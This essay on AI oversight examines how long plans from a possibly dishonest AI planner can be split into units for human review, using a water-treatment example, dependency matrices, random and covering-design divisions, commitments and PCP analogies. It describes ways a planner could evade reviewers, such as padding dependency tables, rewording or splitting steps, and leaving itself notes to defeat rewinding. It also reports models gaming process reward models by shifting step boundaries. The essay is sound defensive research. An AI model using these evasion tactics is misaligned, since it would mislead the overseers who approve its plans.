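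These stopping points divide a plan into runs of consecutive steps. The model behind them is based on the assumption that once a user confirms the result at one point, every earlier step is correct and any later error comes from a later step. That assumption would be dangerous in the water plan. Suppose the utility's reviewer confirms that all is well after step 6, when the water contains both chloramine and phosphate. If lead appears after step 9, she will search only steps 7 to 9. She may well identify step 9 as a cause, but she will have no reason to reopen step 3, and she might never learn that steps 3 and 9 caused the problem together.

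### The right to see steps together

As a compromise, the planner can propose a division and the reviewer can demand to see any steps together, even if they are in different units. The reviewer then still benefits from an honest planner's knowledge of which steps belong together, and she doesn't have to divide a plan she doesn't understand. A dishonest planner can still put steps 3 and 9 in different units, but it can't be sure the reviewer won't demand to see them together.

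Legislators have a comparable right, but they use it to split proposals, whereas the reviewer wants to rejoin steps that belong together. In the US House of Representatives, a member can demand separate votes on the parts of many proposals, provided the parts are distinct enough that something of substance remains when one is taken away. This makes it harder for a majority to pass an unpopular measure by tying it to a popular one. The House's test would not help with the water plan, because steps 3 and 9 are each complete proposals and a member would be entitled to separate votes on them.

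The House rule lets a single member make the demand without the sponsor's consent or a majority vote, a feature worth copying. If only one of the utility's reviewers has worked with lead pipes, she should be able to ask to review the two steps together even if her colleagues see no need.

But the reviewer needs to know more than the legislator does. A member of the House can read the whole proposal and knows which parts she dislikes. The reviewer may think steps 3 and 9 are each fine, so she has to suspect that the combination isn't before she knows to request them together. Choosing steps at random would rarely help. If the plan has three units of four steps, 48 pairs of steps cross a boundary between units, and ten requests for random pairs would have a 21 percent chance of including the dangerous one. In a plan of 1,200 steps divided into 100 units of twelve, a thousand such requests would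 cover about 0.14 percent of the pairs.

She can do much better by asking for steps that have something in common. If she asked to see every step that changes what goes into the water, she would get steps 3 and 9 together, along with perhaps three or four others. To think of that request, she has to know that chemicals in the same pipes can affect each other, but she does not need to know that chloramine can release lead. Software might also suggest such groupings to her. A general sense of how things go wrong in a field may therefore be enough to make good use of the right to divide the plan. However, recognising the danger when she sees both steps takes more specific knowledge, which she must either have or get from someone she can ask.

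She also has to know that the other steps exist. If she has only her own unit and a summary of the rest, the summary may give her no reason to ask for step 9. The FAA board that evaluated pilot training for the 737 MAX was in a similar position. It knew about MCAS, but Boeing's technical pilots had not told it that the system now worked at low speeds too, so it had no reason to ask about the change. For the right to regroup steps to work, every reviewer therefore needs access to a complete list of the steps in the planner's original wording. For a plan of several thousand steps, someone would have to make that list searchable.

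Who answers the request also matters. If the planner decides which steps "change what goes into the water", it is again choosing where to draw a boundary, and it could leave out step 9 on the grounds that ending a purchase changes nothing by itself. The reviewer needs to select the steps herself or delegate this to someone who doesn't gain from the plan's approval. She should also vary her requests, because if she asks the same question about every plan, a planner trained on her approvals may learn to word its steps so that they don't match.

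There is little evidence so far on whether people would use such a right. The closest feature in these studies is Waypoint's option to mark a comment as applying across the whole plan. Developers used it in only one of their 67 interventions, though they may have had little need for it because the plans were small enough for each of them to read whole. In their other comments, they selected a passage in front of them and wrote about that. A reviewer who works in the same way will seldom ask for a step in someone else's unit unless something in her own reminds her of it.

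## Dividing a plan by its dependencies or by a fixed rule

A reviewer with the right to see steps together still has to think of asking for steps 3 and 9. A computer with a list of what each step affects could put the two steps in one unit without anyone asking. Neither the planner nor the reviewer would then choose the boundaries, although someone would still have to write the list.

### A table of dependencies

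The method starts with the quantities that matter, such as the chemistry of the water at the tap or the load on the power supply. Someone goes through the plan and marks which quantities each step changes or relies on. For four steps of the water plan, two of them invented for this purpose, the result might be:

| Step | Water chemistry at the tap | Electrical load |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Switch to chloramine | × | |
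| 6. Install larger pumps | | × |
| 9. End phosphate dosing | × | |
| 11. Change the electricity contract | | × |

Two steps may affect each other if they have marks in the same column. Engineers record such dependencies in a *design structure matrix*, a square table that lists every step both down the side and across the top, with a mark wherever two steps are linked. Here the matrix would link step 3 to step 9 and step 6 to step 11. Pairing 3 with 9 and 6 with 11 keeps the linked steps together, whereas the utility's own division separates them by putting step 3 under treatment, step 6 under construction, and steps 9 and 11 under operating costs.

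There are 5,775 ways to divide twelve steps into three units of four. A computer can count the links between steps that each division cuts and keep the one that cuts fewest. The size of the units has to be limited, because a single unit containing the whole plan would cut no links and so would always be the best division.

Whoever fills in the table doesn't have to know that chloramine can release lead, only that steps 3 and 9 both change what is in the water. But each column has to be neither too narrow nor too broad. If disinfectant and phosphate had separate columns, steps 3 and 9 would have no column in common, and the computer would have no basis for grouping them. Almost every step would have a mark in a column for the annual budget, so almost all the steps would be linked to each other and the important links would be hard to pick out. The utility could leave money out of the table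 and give each unit an allowance instead.

### When separate checks lose nothing

In one case, checking the parts of a computed division gives the same verdict as checking the whole. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues proved this in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* for requirements written in FRET, a NASA tool that lets engineers state what a system must do in a restricted form of English. The check determines whether a set of requirements is *realizable*, meaning that some system could meet all of them whatever inputs it receives.

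Their running example is a controller with twelve requirements for a machine that mixes liquids. Under requirement 1, the controller opens a certain valve when someone presses the start button, unless the liquid has already reached a set level. Under requirement 9, it closes the same valve when someone presses the emergency button. No controller can meet both requirements if someone presses both buttons at once while the liquid is below that level.

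The program links any two requirements that mention the same *state variable*, which is anything the system itself sets or keeps track of, such as the position of a valve. Inputs like the buttons don't count. Requirements connected by a chain of links form a group. The mixer's twelve requirements fall into six groups, only one of which is unrealizable. That group contains requirements 1, 2 and 9, so the program put the conflicting pair together even though they are far apart in the list.

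Let A be what the engineers assume about the system's surroundings, and G the full set of requirements, split into groups G₁ to Gₙ. The theorem is that (A, G) is realizable exactly when every one of (A, G₁), …, (A, Gₙ) is, provided that:

- no two groups share a state variable, and
- the assumption A depends only on inputs and never on the state of the system.

The first condition prevents false approvals. If two groups shared a valve, each could pass alone even though one needed the valve open and the other needed it closed. The second condition, together with the use of the same A for every group, prevents false rejections. Suppose the system only has to work for inputs between 0 and 3, but an engineer checks one group assuming only that the input is above 0. That group could fail because it can't handle an input of 5, which the system never has to handle. Mavridou and colleagues point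 out that engineers can relax the second condition if they only need to trust approvals. As long as the groups share no state variables, the whole is realizable whenever every group is.

The theorem is about whether requirements can all be met, but a similar condition would work for the safety of plans. Reviewers could safely check units separately if no unit changed anything that another unit changed or relied on, and if every safety condition involved quantities from only one unit. A safety condition can also link steps. "Chloramine only with phosphate" involves two quantities, so if someone knew to write it, it would link steps 3 and 9 even in a table with separate columns for disinfectant and phosphate.

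Real systems often fail the test. Three of the ten specifications that Mavridou and colleagues tried to divide stayed whole, including 26 requirements for a pump that gives patients painkillers. One reason was that many requirements mentioned the system's mode, which linked them to each other. Money, staff and deadlines link the steps of a plan in the same way, and a water utility's steps may all act on one network of pipes. Even in the jet engine, most known interfaces crossed a boundary. The realistic aim is usually to cut few links, since cutting none would leave the plan undivided.

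### Cutting as few links as possible

In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur automated this for systems of true-or-false variables, in which each variable's next value may depend on the current values of others. Their program represents the system as a *hypergraph*, in which a link can join any number of points instead of only two. For each variable, the program draws one link that joins it to every variable that depends on it. If five variables in another part of the system depend on the same variable, a boundary between the parts cuts one link rather than five, which is appropriate because only one value has to cross.

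The program then looks for a way to divide the hypergraph into a given number of roughly equal parts while cutting as few links as possible. Trying every division would take far too long for a large system, so Nam and Alur use an existing tool, hMETIS. It merges closely linked points until the hypergraph is small, divides the small version, then undoes the merges in stages, adjusting the boundaries at each stage. They run it with six limits on how unequal the parts may be and keep the division whose largest part has the fewest variables, counting those it exchanges with other parts.

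In 14 examples, the largest part was never bigger than in their earlier divisions by hand, and in five it was about 20 to 40 percent smaller. They concluded that dividing by hand seemed unnecessary. The effect on checking time was less consistent. Compared with a program that checks the whole system at once, again on 14 examples, their method was faster on ten and slower on four. The time fell from 157 seconds to 0.3 in one case and rose from 0.1 seconds to 351 in another. The gains came where each part needed only a simple assumption about the others, as in the assume-guarantee reasoning described earlier.

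The number of parts also affected how long checking took, with no obvious pattern. One system took 1,526 seconds to check in two parts and 0.7 seconds in four. Another took 283 seconds in two parts, but the program did not finish within two hours with three or four.

*Breaking up is hard to do* (Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, 2008) provides evidence, from a different set of systems, on whether better boundaries would have prevented these failures. The researchers considered every way of dividing each system in two. This is practical only for small systems, because 12 components can be divided in two in 2,047 ways and 40 components in about 550 billion. They used two verification programs and enlarged the systems by adding more copies of repeated tasks. They called the results discouraging. Separate checking could handle larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and even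 then those systems were only a few sizes larger.

Even the best division in two usually saved those systems too little effort, presumably because finding out what each part needed from the other took as much effort as the smaller parts saved. The choice of boundary was therefore not the main obstacle. People who divide a plan can expect something similar, because short units are quick to read but someone has to check the assumptions that connect them.

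The study measured how large a system the programs could handle, not how many errors a division hides. Assume-guarantee reasoning doesn't lose errors at the boundaries between parts, so a bad division only made the programs use more time and memory. Reviewers who rely on summaries don't have that protection, and a bad division can make them miss errors. The study also covered only divisions into two parts, whereas some of Nam and Alur's largest gains came with four. And a program can at least attempt to check the whole system undivided, which a human reviewer can't do with a plan of 1,200 steps.

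### The line break as a boundary

An organisation can also adopt a fixed rule before anyone has written the plan. This stops either side from tailoring the rule to a particular plan, but the planner can still design the plan around the rule.

AI developers have a lot of experience with one such rule. A *process reward model* scores each step of another model's reasoning, so developers have to decide where each step ends. In an influential early example, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to maths problems. To make the steps easy to separate, they first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line, so a step was whatever that model wrote between two line breaks.

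Line breaks can affect a solution's score. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step, or line, is correct. Ten lines at 98 percent each give a score of 82 percent. If the writer merged them into five longer lines and each still got 98 percent, the score would be 90 percent. This did no harm in their experiments, because they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

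Other researchers did train models on step scores, and some of the models changed how they divided their answers into steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried a reward design that subtracted an average score once for every step, so of two answers with the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The model learned to write its whole answer as one enormous step, which could no longer be scored step by step. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average in a way that didn't depend on the number of steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models inflated the number of steps under some reward designs and collapsed their solutions into a single step under another, which had no penalty to prevent it.

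These results are closer to the worry about planners than Google's reward-hacking run is, in which a model changed what it wrote about its shortcuts. Here, models learned to move the boundaries between steps because training rewarded them for it, and nothing suggests that anyone intended this. But the models were writing maths solutions, and they changed only the number of steps. The experiments didn't test whether a model would learn to separate two steps that are harmful together.

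*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that most methods split text at fixed markers such as line breaks, and that the field has no principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends. A scoring model may then mark down a valid step because the split came at an awkward point. *TRACES* (2026) also found no agreed definition of a step, and *PDCR* (2026) describes line breaks and sentence endings as the most common boundaries. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) split the text wherever the model writes three hash signs, because the model already tends to put them between steps.

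### Taking the boundary away from the writer

In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) divided a model's text wherever the model gave a low probability to the word it wrote next. They set the threshold so that about 2 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) became cut points. In maths solutions, only 2.7 percent of the cut points were line breaks, while about a fifth were inside mathematical expressions. In computer code, 80 percent were in comments, mostly where the comments outlined the lines that followed.

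This method still takes the boundary from the writer, but uses its uncertainty rather than its formatting. A model can't change its uncertainty as easily as it can move a line break, but training can change both. *PRPO* (2026), which also cuts at peaks of uncertainty, acknowledges the concern that the peaks might fade during training, but in its experiments they became more pronounced. Developers could also measure the uncertainty of a separate model reading the same text, which would give the writer less control over the boundary.

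Another approach keeps the writer's steps but changes how they are rewarded. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), the grader judges each step, then merges neighbouring steps that got the same verdict and gives the merged block a single reward. A writer therefore no longer gains by splitting one correct step into five. But this wouldn't help with steps 3 and 9, because the grader judges every step before merging any.

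People can also fix the outline themselves. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which human designers list the subtasks in advance, such as design, coding, review and testing for a piece of software. The designers can include a checking stage that the model might have skipped. But a fixed outline can't adapt to an unusual task, so in many systems people set the main stages and the model divides each one further. In plan review, that would let the planner choose the finer divisions.

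For process reward models, the exact position of a boundary may not matter much. Liu and colleagues also scored solutions at five random positions and used the scores to pick the best of 64 answers. With one scoring model, the chosen answer was correct 90.2 percent of the time using random positions and 90.5 percent using the low-confidence points. With the other, the figures were 87.0 and 85.8 percent.

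A likely reason is that these boundaries hide only later steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that the score at each step is based on the problem and all the text so far, but not on the steps that follow. A model that scored the water plan this way would still have step 3 in its input when it scored step 9, whereas the reviewer of operating costs would not see step 3. The result for random positions therefore gives little reason to think that boundaries between human reviewers are equally unimportant.

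A boundary can cause problems even if it hides only the steps that come after it. In some of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the model learned to answer maths problems with "Thank you." or nothing. The scoring model gave these answers high marks because it had no way to detect that no solution would follow.

### Dividing until each part can be verified

A newer rule divides a task according to what people or programs can check. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose "contract-first decomposition" for AI agents that delegate tasks to other agents or to people. An agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps dividing the task until each part suits an available verification method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

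This rule is safe for a proof, but in a plan further division can make interactions harder to see. In the water plan, three units of four steps keep 18 pairs of steps together, six units of two keep only six, and twelve units of one keep none. Each unit also becomes easier to verify as it shrinks. Steps 3 and 9 would both pass their tests, since an instrument can confirm that the water contains the right dose of chloramine and an invoice can confirm that the utility has stopped buying phosphate.

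The rule is a sensible way to check that a contractor has done a job, but it doesn't check whether the job was a good idea in combination with another one. When Tomašev and colleagues discuss permissions, they do want the combined effect of many individual permissions to respect the safety conditions of the whole system. The same idea could extend to how tasks are divided. Each time an agent splits a task, it could be required to name a test for the recombined result, as software teams test modules together after testing each alone. At the utility, that might mean running the new water through old lead pipes before carrying out either step. But someone has to think of the test, and if no precise test of the combination exists, the agent should not make the split.

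### Who fills in the table

Dividing a plan by its dependencies takes the choice of boundaries away from the planner only if the planner doesn't supply the dependencies. Letting it supply them is very tempting, because it knows the plan best and could do so at once. The task is also large: a plan of 1,200 steps has 719,400 pairs of steps, and even a table of those steps against 50 quantities would have 60,000 cells.

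It could hide the interaction most simply by omitting step 9's mark for water chemistry. A reviewer who checked that cell would notice, but the table was meant to save her from checking every step against every other.

A planner can also hide a link by adding other true links to the table. Suppose the table correctly links step 3 to step 9, and each unit can have at most four steps. The planner adds, truthfully, that steps 1 to 4 all use the same crew and that steps 9 to 12 all need the same manager's signature. This links every pair of steps within each group, adding twelve links. The utility's original division now cuts only the dangerous link between steps 3 and 9, while any division that keeps those steps together must cut at least six links, so the computer will choose the original division. Giving the important links more weight would prevent this, but someone would have to know which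 links are important.

The wording of the steps also affects how they are grouped, even if the table is complete and accurate. Mavridou and colleagues used a program to divide nine requirements for an aircraft's flight control computers into seven groups. Many of the requirements were long lists joined by "and", and when the team wrote the items out separately, the same content became 79 requirements in 38 groups. They did this to speed up the analysis, and one checking program that had run for 12 hours without finishing then took 16 seconds. A planner could likewise combine or split steps to influence which ones are grouped together.

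Nam and Alur's program avoids some of these problems because it reads the dependencies from the system's description, where the rule for updating each variable includes the other variables it depends on. If a plan consists of software, a reviewer could extract many of the dependencies in the same way. A plan in ordinary prose has no such rules, so a person or another AI system has to judge what each step affects.

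The reviewers could keep more control by fixing the list of quantities before they see the plan and having someone with no stake in its approval fill in the marks. They could also ask the planner for its own table and compare the two. An honest planner would add links they had missed, and they could question the planner about any mark that appears only in their table. But their list can include only quantities they have thought of, so an interaction that only the planner understands will have no column unless the planner suggests one.

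## Random and overlapping divisions

Steps can be assigned to review units at random without a list of dependencies. Steps 3 and 9 of the water plan may then end up in the same unit even if nobody has ever connected disinfectants with phosphate. A single random division separates them 73 percent of the time, which is poor protection, but reviewers can draw more divisions.

### Fixing the plan before the draw

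The procedure has three stages:

1. The planner files the full text of the plan and can't change it afterwards. This is the *commitment*.
2. Someone other than the planner assigns the steps to units by chance, for instance by drawing numbers in public.
3. Reviewers judge each unit. They repeat the second and third stages as often as they can afford, preferably with different people.

The commitment only has to stop the plan from changing, not keep it secret, so the planner could leave a copy with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that is calculated from the text and that changes if anyone alters even a comma.

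The utility has to commit to its numbered list of steps before the draw. Suppose it learns before committing that the steps numbered 2, 3, 9 and 12 will go to one reviewer. It can then swap the numbers of steps 8 and 9, so that the end of phosphate dosing goes to someone else. This reduces the chance that a reviewer sees the dangerous pair together from 27 percent to zero, even if the draw was fair.

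Cryptographers use the same order of events in *cut-and-choose* protocols, which resemble the way two children share a cake when one cuts and the other chooses. Suppose Alice wants Bob to run a scrambled program that he can't inspect. She sends him 40 copies. Bob picks 20 at random, and Alice has to unscramble them. If all 20 are correct, he runs the other 20 and accepts the majority answer. To make him accept a wrong answer, Alice must corrupt at least 11 copies, and Bob must pick none of them. If she corrupts 11, the chance of this is about 1 in 13,764. If she knew his choice before she sent the copies, she could corrupt the other 20 without being caught.

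*Probabilistic Atomic Swaps for Bitcoin and Friends* (2026) describes a protocol for exchanging digital currencies in which one party sends a batch of commitments, the other picks half of them at random, and the first must open those. *Proof of All* (2019) explains that the commitment is meant to prevent the prover from cheating based on what the verifier selects.

Plan review can follow the same order of events as cut-and-choose, but the same odds don't apply. Alice's copies are all supposed to do the same thing, so taking the majority result overrides a corrupt copy. The steps of a plan are all different, and one bad pair of steps is enough to cause the harm.

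A planner also shouldn't get a new random division for a plan that has already failed. If new reviewers judged each resubmission and nobody kept a record of earlier rejections, the water plan would have a 98 percent chance of passing within three tries, with one random division per try.

If reviewers question the planner as well as read its text, the planner could adjust its answer to one reviewer after hearing what another had asked. If the planner is an AI model, reviewers can prevent this without a commitment. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. The model can't fit its second answer to the first question because it no longer has a record of that question. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes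 somewhere the verifier doesn't restore.

### How often steps meet

Take a plan of *n* steps, divided at random into units of *s*. Wherever step 3 lands, its unit has *s* − 1 other places, and each of the other *n* − 1 steps is equally likely to get one of them. The chance that step 9 does is therefore

(*s* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

When twelve steps are divided at random into units of four, a given pair of steps shares a unit with probability 3/11, or 27 percent. With ten independent divisions, the probability that the pair shares a unit at least once rises to 1 − (8/11)¹⁰, or 96 percent, but there are 30 units to review instead of three. A reviewer should prefer one random division to the planner's own if the planner is more than 73 percent likely to hide the pair in separate units, and should prefer ten if the planner is more than about 4 percent likely to do so.

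If an interaction needs *k* steps, all of them have to share a unit. The same argument, applied to one step after another, gives

(*s* − 1)(*s* − 2)…(*s* − *k* + 1) / (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *k* + 1).

For three steps of the water plan, this is (3 × 2)/(11 × 10), or 5.5 percent.

| Steps in the interaction | Together in one division | Together at least once in ten | Divisions needed for 95 percent |
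|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 96% | 10 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 43% | 54 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 6% | 493 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

The chance that one unit contains every step of an interaction falls by a factor of roughly *n*/*s* or more with each extra step, so it quickly becomes small in long plans. In a plan of 1,200 steps with units of twelve, a given pair of steps shares a unit in one division out of 109, and a given group of three in one out of about 13,000. Reviewers would need about 325 divisions, or 32,500 units, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a given pair in the same unit.

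Larger units help a lot. If the utility's reviewers take six steps at a time, ten divisions have an 87 percent chance of putting three given steps in the same unit at least once, up from 43 percent, and the reviewers still read the same total number of steps. How much a reviewer can keep in mind at once limits the size of a unit, and that limit was a reason for dividing the plan.

### Seeing the pair and noticing the problem

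These are the chances that somebody sees the steps together. The chance that a division exposes the problem is that figure multiplied by the chance that a reviewer who sees the steps together notices the problem. If reviewers notice it half the time, a single division of the water plan exposes the lead 14 percent of the time.

The chance that ten divisions expose the problem depends on why reviewers miss things. If each reviewer has a separate one-in-two chance of noticing, perhaps because half of them are tired that day, ten divisions expose the problem 77 percent of the time. If instead there is a one-in-two chance that all of them know the chemistry and a one-in-two chance that none does, the figure is 48 percent, and extra divisions cannot raise it above 50. Repeated divisions can make up for bad luck in the assignment but not for knowledge that every reviewer lacks. If only a superhuman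 planner understands an interaction, reviewers' chance of noticing it may be close to zero, and putting the steps together more often would hardly help.

### Planned overlap

Random divisions waste some effort, because they bring certain pairs together several times before others have met once. Reviewers can avoid this by planning the overlap. A *covering design* is a list of units chosen so that every pair of steps, or every group of three, appears together in at least one of them. Gordon and Stinson, in *Coverings*, tabulate the smallest known designs. For units of four steps:

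| Units needed | 12 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| To read every step once | 3 | 8 |
| To include every pair | 12 | 88 |
| To include every group of three | 57 | 1,240 |

Twelve well-chosen units therefore include all 66 pairs of steps in the water plan, so some reviewer is certain to see steps 3 and 9 together. Four random divisions also produce twelve units, but they have only a 72 percent chance of including a given pair. Because of how they overlap, the twelve well-chosen units can't be sorted into four complete divisions. Reviewers who also want every round to cover the whole plan exactly once need five rounds, or 15 units.

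The planned units are much less effective at catching interactions among three or more steps. Each unit of four contains four groups of three, so twelve units contain at most 48 of the 220 possible groups. If the design is public and its units are always the same, a planner can look up the groups left out, of which there are at least 172, and arrange its plan so that the harmful combination is one of them and is certain to be missed. Four random divisions include a given group of three only about 20 percent of the time, but the planner can't find a group that is sure to be missed.

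Reviewers can have both advantages if they fix the design in advance and, after the commitment, randomly assign steps to places in it. Every pair of steps still appears together in at least one unit. In a twelve-unit design, only six pairs appear twice, and no two of those pairs share a step, so no group of three appears twice and the design contains exactly 48 different groups of three. Random assignment gives any particular group of three a 48 in 220 chance, or 22 percent, of being included. This is slightly higher than the chance with four random divisions, which require the same amount of reading. When a suitable design exists, there seems to be no good reason to use purely random units instead.

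The *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026) holds the best known designs for fewer than 100 steps and units of up to 25. A longer plan of 1,200 steps has 719,400 pairs of steps, and a unit of twelve contains 66, so including every pair takes at least 10,900 units. At 20 minutes a unit, reviewing them would take more than 3,600 hours, far less than the 60,000 hours the FAA spent on the redesigned 737 MAX. Including every group of three steps would take at least 1.3 million units.

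### How many conditions cause a failure

Covering every pair of steps would be enough if harmful interactions rarely needed more than two. The best evidence on this comes from software testing. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system to find how many conditions have to hold at once to trigger a failure, and compared the results with earlier studies of other software. No failure in any of the studies needed more than six conditions, and most needed only one or two.

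Of the medical device recalls, 109 gave enough detail to count the conditions behind the fault. Tests of every pair of settings would have caught 97 percent of these faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed under two conditions, when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70 percent of failures. *Our Research Program*, a later summary from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, gives the same maximum of six conditions after thousands of failure reports.

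One of the programs, NASA's Remote Agent, wrote plans for running a spacecraft without human help. Tests of every pair of inputs found over 80 percent of the faults that affected whether it could find a workable plan, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

A software test covers far more combinations than a reviewer sees in one unit. Each test of a program with 20 settings gives every setting a value, so it tries 190 pairs of values, while a unit of four steps contains only six pairs. If each setting has ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ combinations of all 20 settings, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four. To match this efficiency, the utility would have to run or simulate the whole plan, for instance by passing the final water through old pipes. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method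 may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, as the effect of a plan often does. A reviewer of a random unit therefore needs to know when each step happens as well as what it is.

### Faults that nobody chose

The faults in these studies were mostly accidental. According to a note with the data from NIST, all but one of its studies used naturally occurring errors. The exception, a study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, used errors that researchers had planted. A programmer who makes a mistake doesn't choose how many conditions it will take to trigger it, and the mistake stays the same when testers change their methods.

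Suppose a planner is trained on approvals, and of every 100 harmful plans it writes, 90 need two steps to do their harm and ten need three. Reviewers use the twelve-unit design and always recognise a harmful combination when they see all of it. They reject all 90 plans that need two steps and about two of the ten that need three. Every harmful plan that passes therefore needs three steps, and developers who train on the approved plans will reward no other kind of harmful plan. The earlier finding that most failures need one or two conditions would tell reviewers little about the plans they approve.

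One mildly reassuring result in the software data is that failures in finished products took fewer conditions to trigger than failures in products under development. Kuhn and colleagues had expected the opposite, because testing should remove the simple faults first. But they compared different products from different teams, not the same product before and after testing, and no programmer was learning from which faults had survived.

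A planner could also deliberately spread an interaction over more steps. The utility might end phosphate dosing in four equal cuts. With the switch to chloramine, that makes five steps, too many for a unit of four. The formula overstates how well this would work, because a reviewer doesn't always need to see every step. A reviewer who sees the switch to chloramine next to a single cut in phosphate may well ask whether there are more cuts. Spreading the harm hides it best when no part looks suspicious without the rest, as with the three 40-kilowatt loads. Nobody has measured how hard it is for a planner to find interactions of that kind.

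Random units do at least keep training on approvals from teaching a planner where to put the boundaries.

### Proofs that a few random readings can check

Random spot checks work well for mathematical proofs if someone rewrites the proof first. One wrong line in a million is enough to invalidate an ordinary proof, and a reader who samples a hundred lines will almost certainly miss it. In 1992, computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, which shows that any such proof can be rewritten as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, in which a few random readings are likely to expose any error. Quanta Magazine (2022) compares this to reformatting a restaurant bill of any length so that a diner can check the total with a few queries.

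Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* explains that a computer can rewrite a proof, without making it much longer, so that a checker can read as few as three bits of it. If she reads 300 bits, a correct proof always passes, and a wrong one convinces her with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The rewriting has two purposes, the first of which is to make errors local. A computer can translate the question of whether a proof exists into a long list of conditions, each involving only three bits. If a purported proof is wrong, at least one condition fails, and anyone can see the failure by looking at those three bits. But *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* points out that as few as one of the *n* conditions may fail, in which case a random check finds the error only one time in *n*.

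The second job is to spread the error. A message of three bits can be turned into a list of seven entries, one for each way to select one or more of the bits. Each entry records whether its selection contains an odd number of ones. If two messages differ, even in a single bit, their lists differ in exactly four places, so someone who compares one random entry has a 4/7 chance of detecting the difference. For a message of 100 bits, the chance is still just over half, but the list has about 10³⁰ entries, so the proofs of the theorem also rely on more compact codes.

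A cheat might hand in a list that doesn't come from any message. To catch this, the checker picks two selections at random and tests whether their entries agree with the entry for the two combined. If at least a tenth of the list would have to change to make it consistent, the list fails this test at least 5 percent of the time, and she can repeat the test. Copying the faulty line all over the proof wouldn't replace such a code because, as Arora notes, a cheat could hand in a version without the copies.

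### Whether a plan could work the same way

The PCP theorem applies to proofs in a formal language, where a computer can decide whether each small condition holds. Whether two steps of a plan are harmful together often depends on human judgment, or on chemistry that nobody has written into the plan. Human judgment is a *black box*, meaning that it gives answers but nobody can examine how it produces them. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) consider cases like this, including a model that proposes a plan in ordinary language and argues at length that it will work. They point out that the PCP theorem becomes false once a computation can consult a black box.

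A related result rules out a broader class of methods. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that there is no general way to give short, checkable arguments about computations that consult a random black box, even if the checker can ask the prover questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that, intuitively, the checker has to verify every one of the black box's answers if the result depends on all of them.

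The water plan has this problem. Only one of its 66 pairs of steps is harmful. If the only way to learn whether a pair is harmful is to ask a chemist about that pair, then a reviewer who asks about 20 random pairs has a 30 percent chance of finding the harmful one, and rewriting the plan will not improve that chance.

Chen and colleagues show that spot checks can work again if the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. A wrong result then requires many wrong answers, and a random sample will probably include at least one of them. If more than a tenth of the answers have to be wrong, 20 random checks miss all of them at most 12 percent of the time. Guan and colleagues tested their own method on robust computations that consulted a simple image classifier up to 67 million times. The verifier typically needed only about 76 queries,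 with a chance of about one in a trillion of accepting a wrong result.

The verdict on a plan is usually not robust in this way, since one overlooked pair can turn a safe plan into a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That would help with a chemist's occasional slips, but not with a question that nobody asks or that every chemist gets wrong. They also leave open how to check a task when the verifier has no description of the computation that would settle it. Reviewers of a superhuman plan may often be in that position.

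Even so, the first half of the PCP construction, which makes errors local, has a rough counterpart for plans. The utility could attach to each step a statement of what the water contains once the step is complete. The statement for step 9 would read "chloramine, no phosphate", and a reviewer who knew the chemistry could object without seeing step 3. To hide the combination, the planner would have to make a false statement somewhere. For example, it could drop chloramine from the list between steps 5 and 6, but anyone who compared those two statements could catch the omission.

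This doesn't spread the error, so a reviewer who checks one random join between consecutive statements has only a one-in-eleven chance of finding the false one. But in piecewise review, reviewers can together check every join, so confining the error to one join may be enough. Someone still has to choose what the statements cover, as with the columns of a dependency table.

### The cost of scattered steps

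A random unit might contain the switch to chloramine, a pump, a staff training course and a change of electricity contract. Steps are harder to understand when separated from the steps around them, so a reviewer is less likely to notice a problem even when she has both of the steps involved in front of her.

Research on code review gives indirect support for this concern. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had developers look for defects in changes to a program. Some defects were *delocalised*: a reviewer had to combine information from several places to recognise them. Developers with more working memory were moderately better at finding these, but working memory made almost no difference with other defects. The harmful pairs that random units should expose are all delocalised, so they may place the same demands on a reviewer. The experiment also confirmed that people review small changes more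 effectively, which counts against making units much larger. But the results were inconclusive on whether the order in which people see a change's parts matters, and no one reviewed a random selection of parts.

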